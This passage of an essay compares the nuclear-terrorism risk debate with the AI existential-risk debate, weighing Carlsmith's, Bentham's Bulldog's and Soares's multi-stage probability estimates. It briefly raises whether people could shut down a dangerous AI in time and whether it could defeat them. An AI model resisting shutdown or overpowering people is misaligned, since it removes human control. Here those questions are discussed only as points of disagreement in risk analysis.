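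The AI dispute differs from the nuclear one because its participants disagree about which outcome requires a long list of events. Everyone in the nuclear dispute agrees that terrorists have to complete a plan while other people try to stop them. In the AI dispute, Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog describe a catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong, while Soares describes survival as requiring many things to go right. Neither description is neutral, and the chain rule can't help anyone choose between them because it holds for both.

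The two lists can fit into one calculation. Bentham's Bulldog gives five separate ways to be saved, and most of Soares's conditions describe what one of them, better safety methods, would require. If those methods required all fifteen conditions, each condition would need a probability of about 98 percent to give the methods a 70 percent chance of success. Someone persuaded by Soares might cut that chance to 10 percent. With the other four numbers unchanged, the total risk would rise from 2.6 to 7.8 percent, still far below 90. The two sides must therefore also disagree about whether ordinary training will produce safe systems, whether people would shut down a dangerous one in time, and whether it could defeat them. Those questions are narrower than whether the calculation commits the multiple-stage fallacy, and experiments on real AI systems can provide evidence on at least the first.

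The gap between estimates also affects policy differently in the two debates. At Mueller's odds, the danger of a terrorist bomb is small enough to set aside, and at Bunn's it justifies a large effort. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk from AI at 2.6 percent, still thinks AI is more likely to kill his readers than a car accident is, and he urges many of them to work on making it safe. Harms agrees about that work but, unlike Bentham's Bulldog, thinks humanity has to stop building more powerful systems until researchers have caught up.
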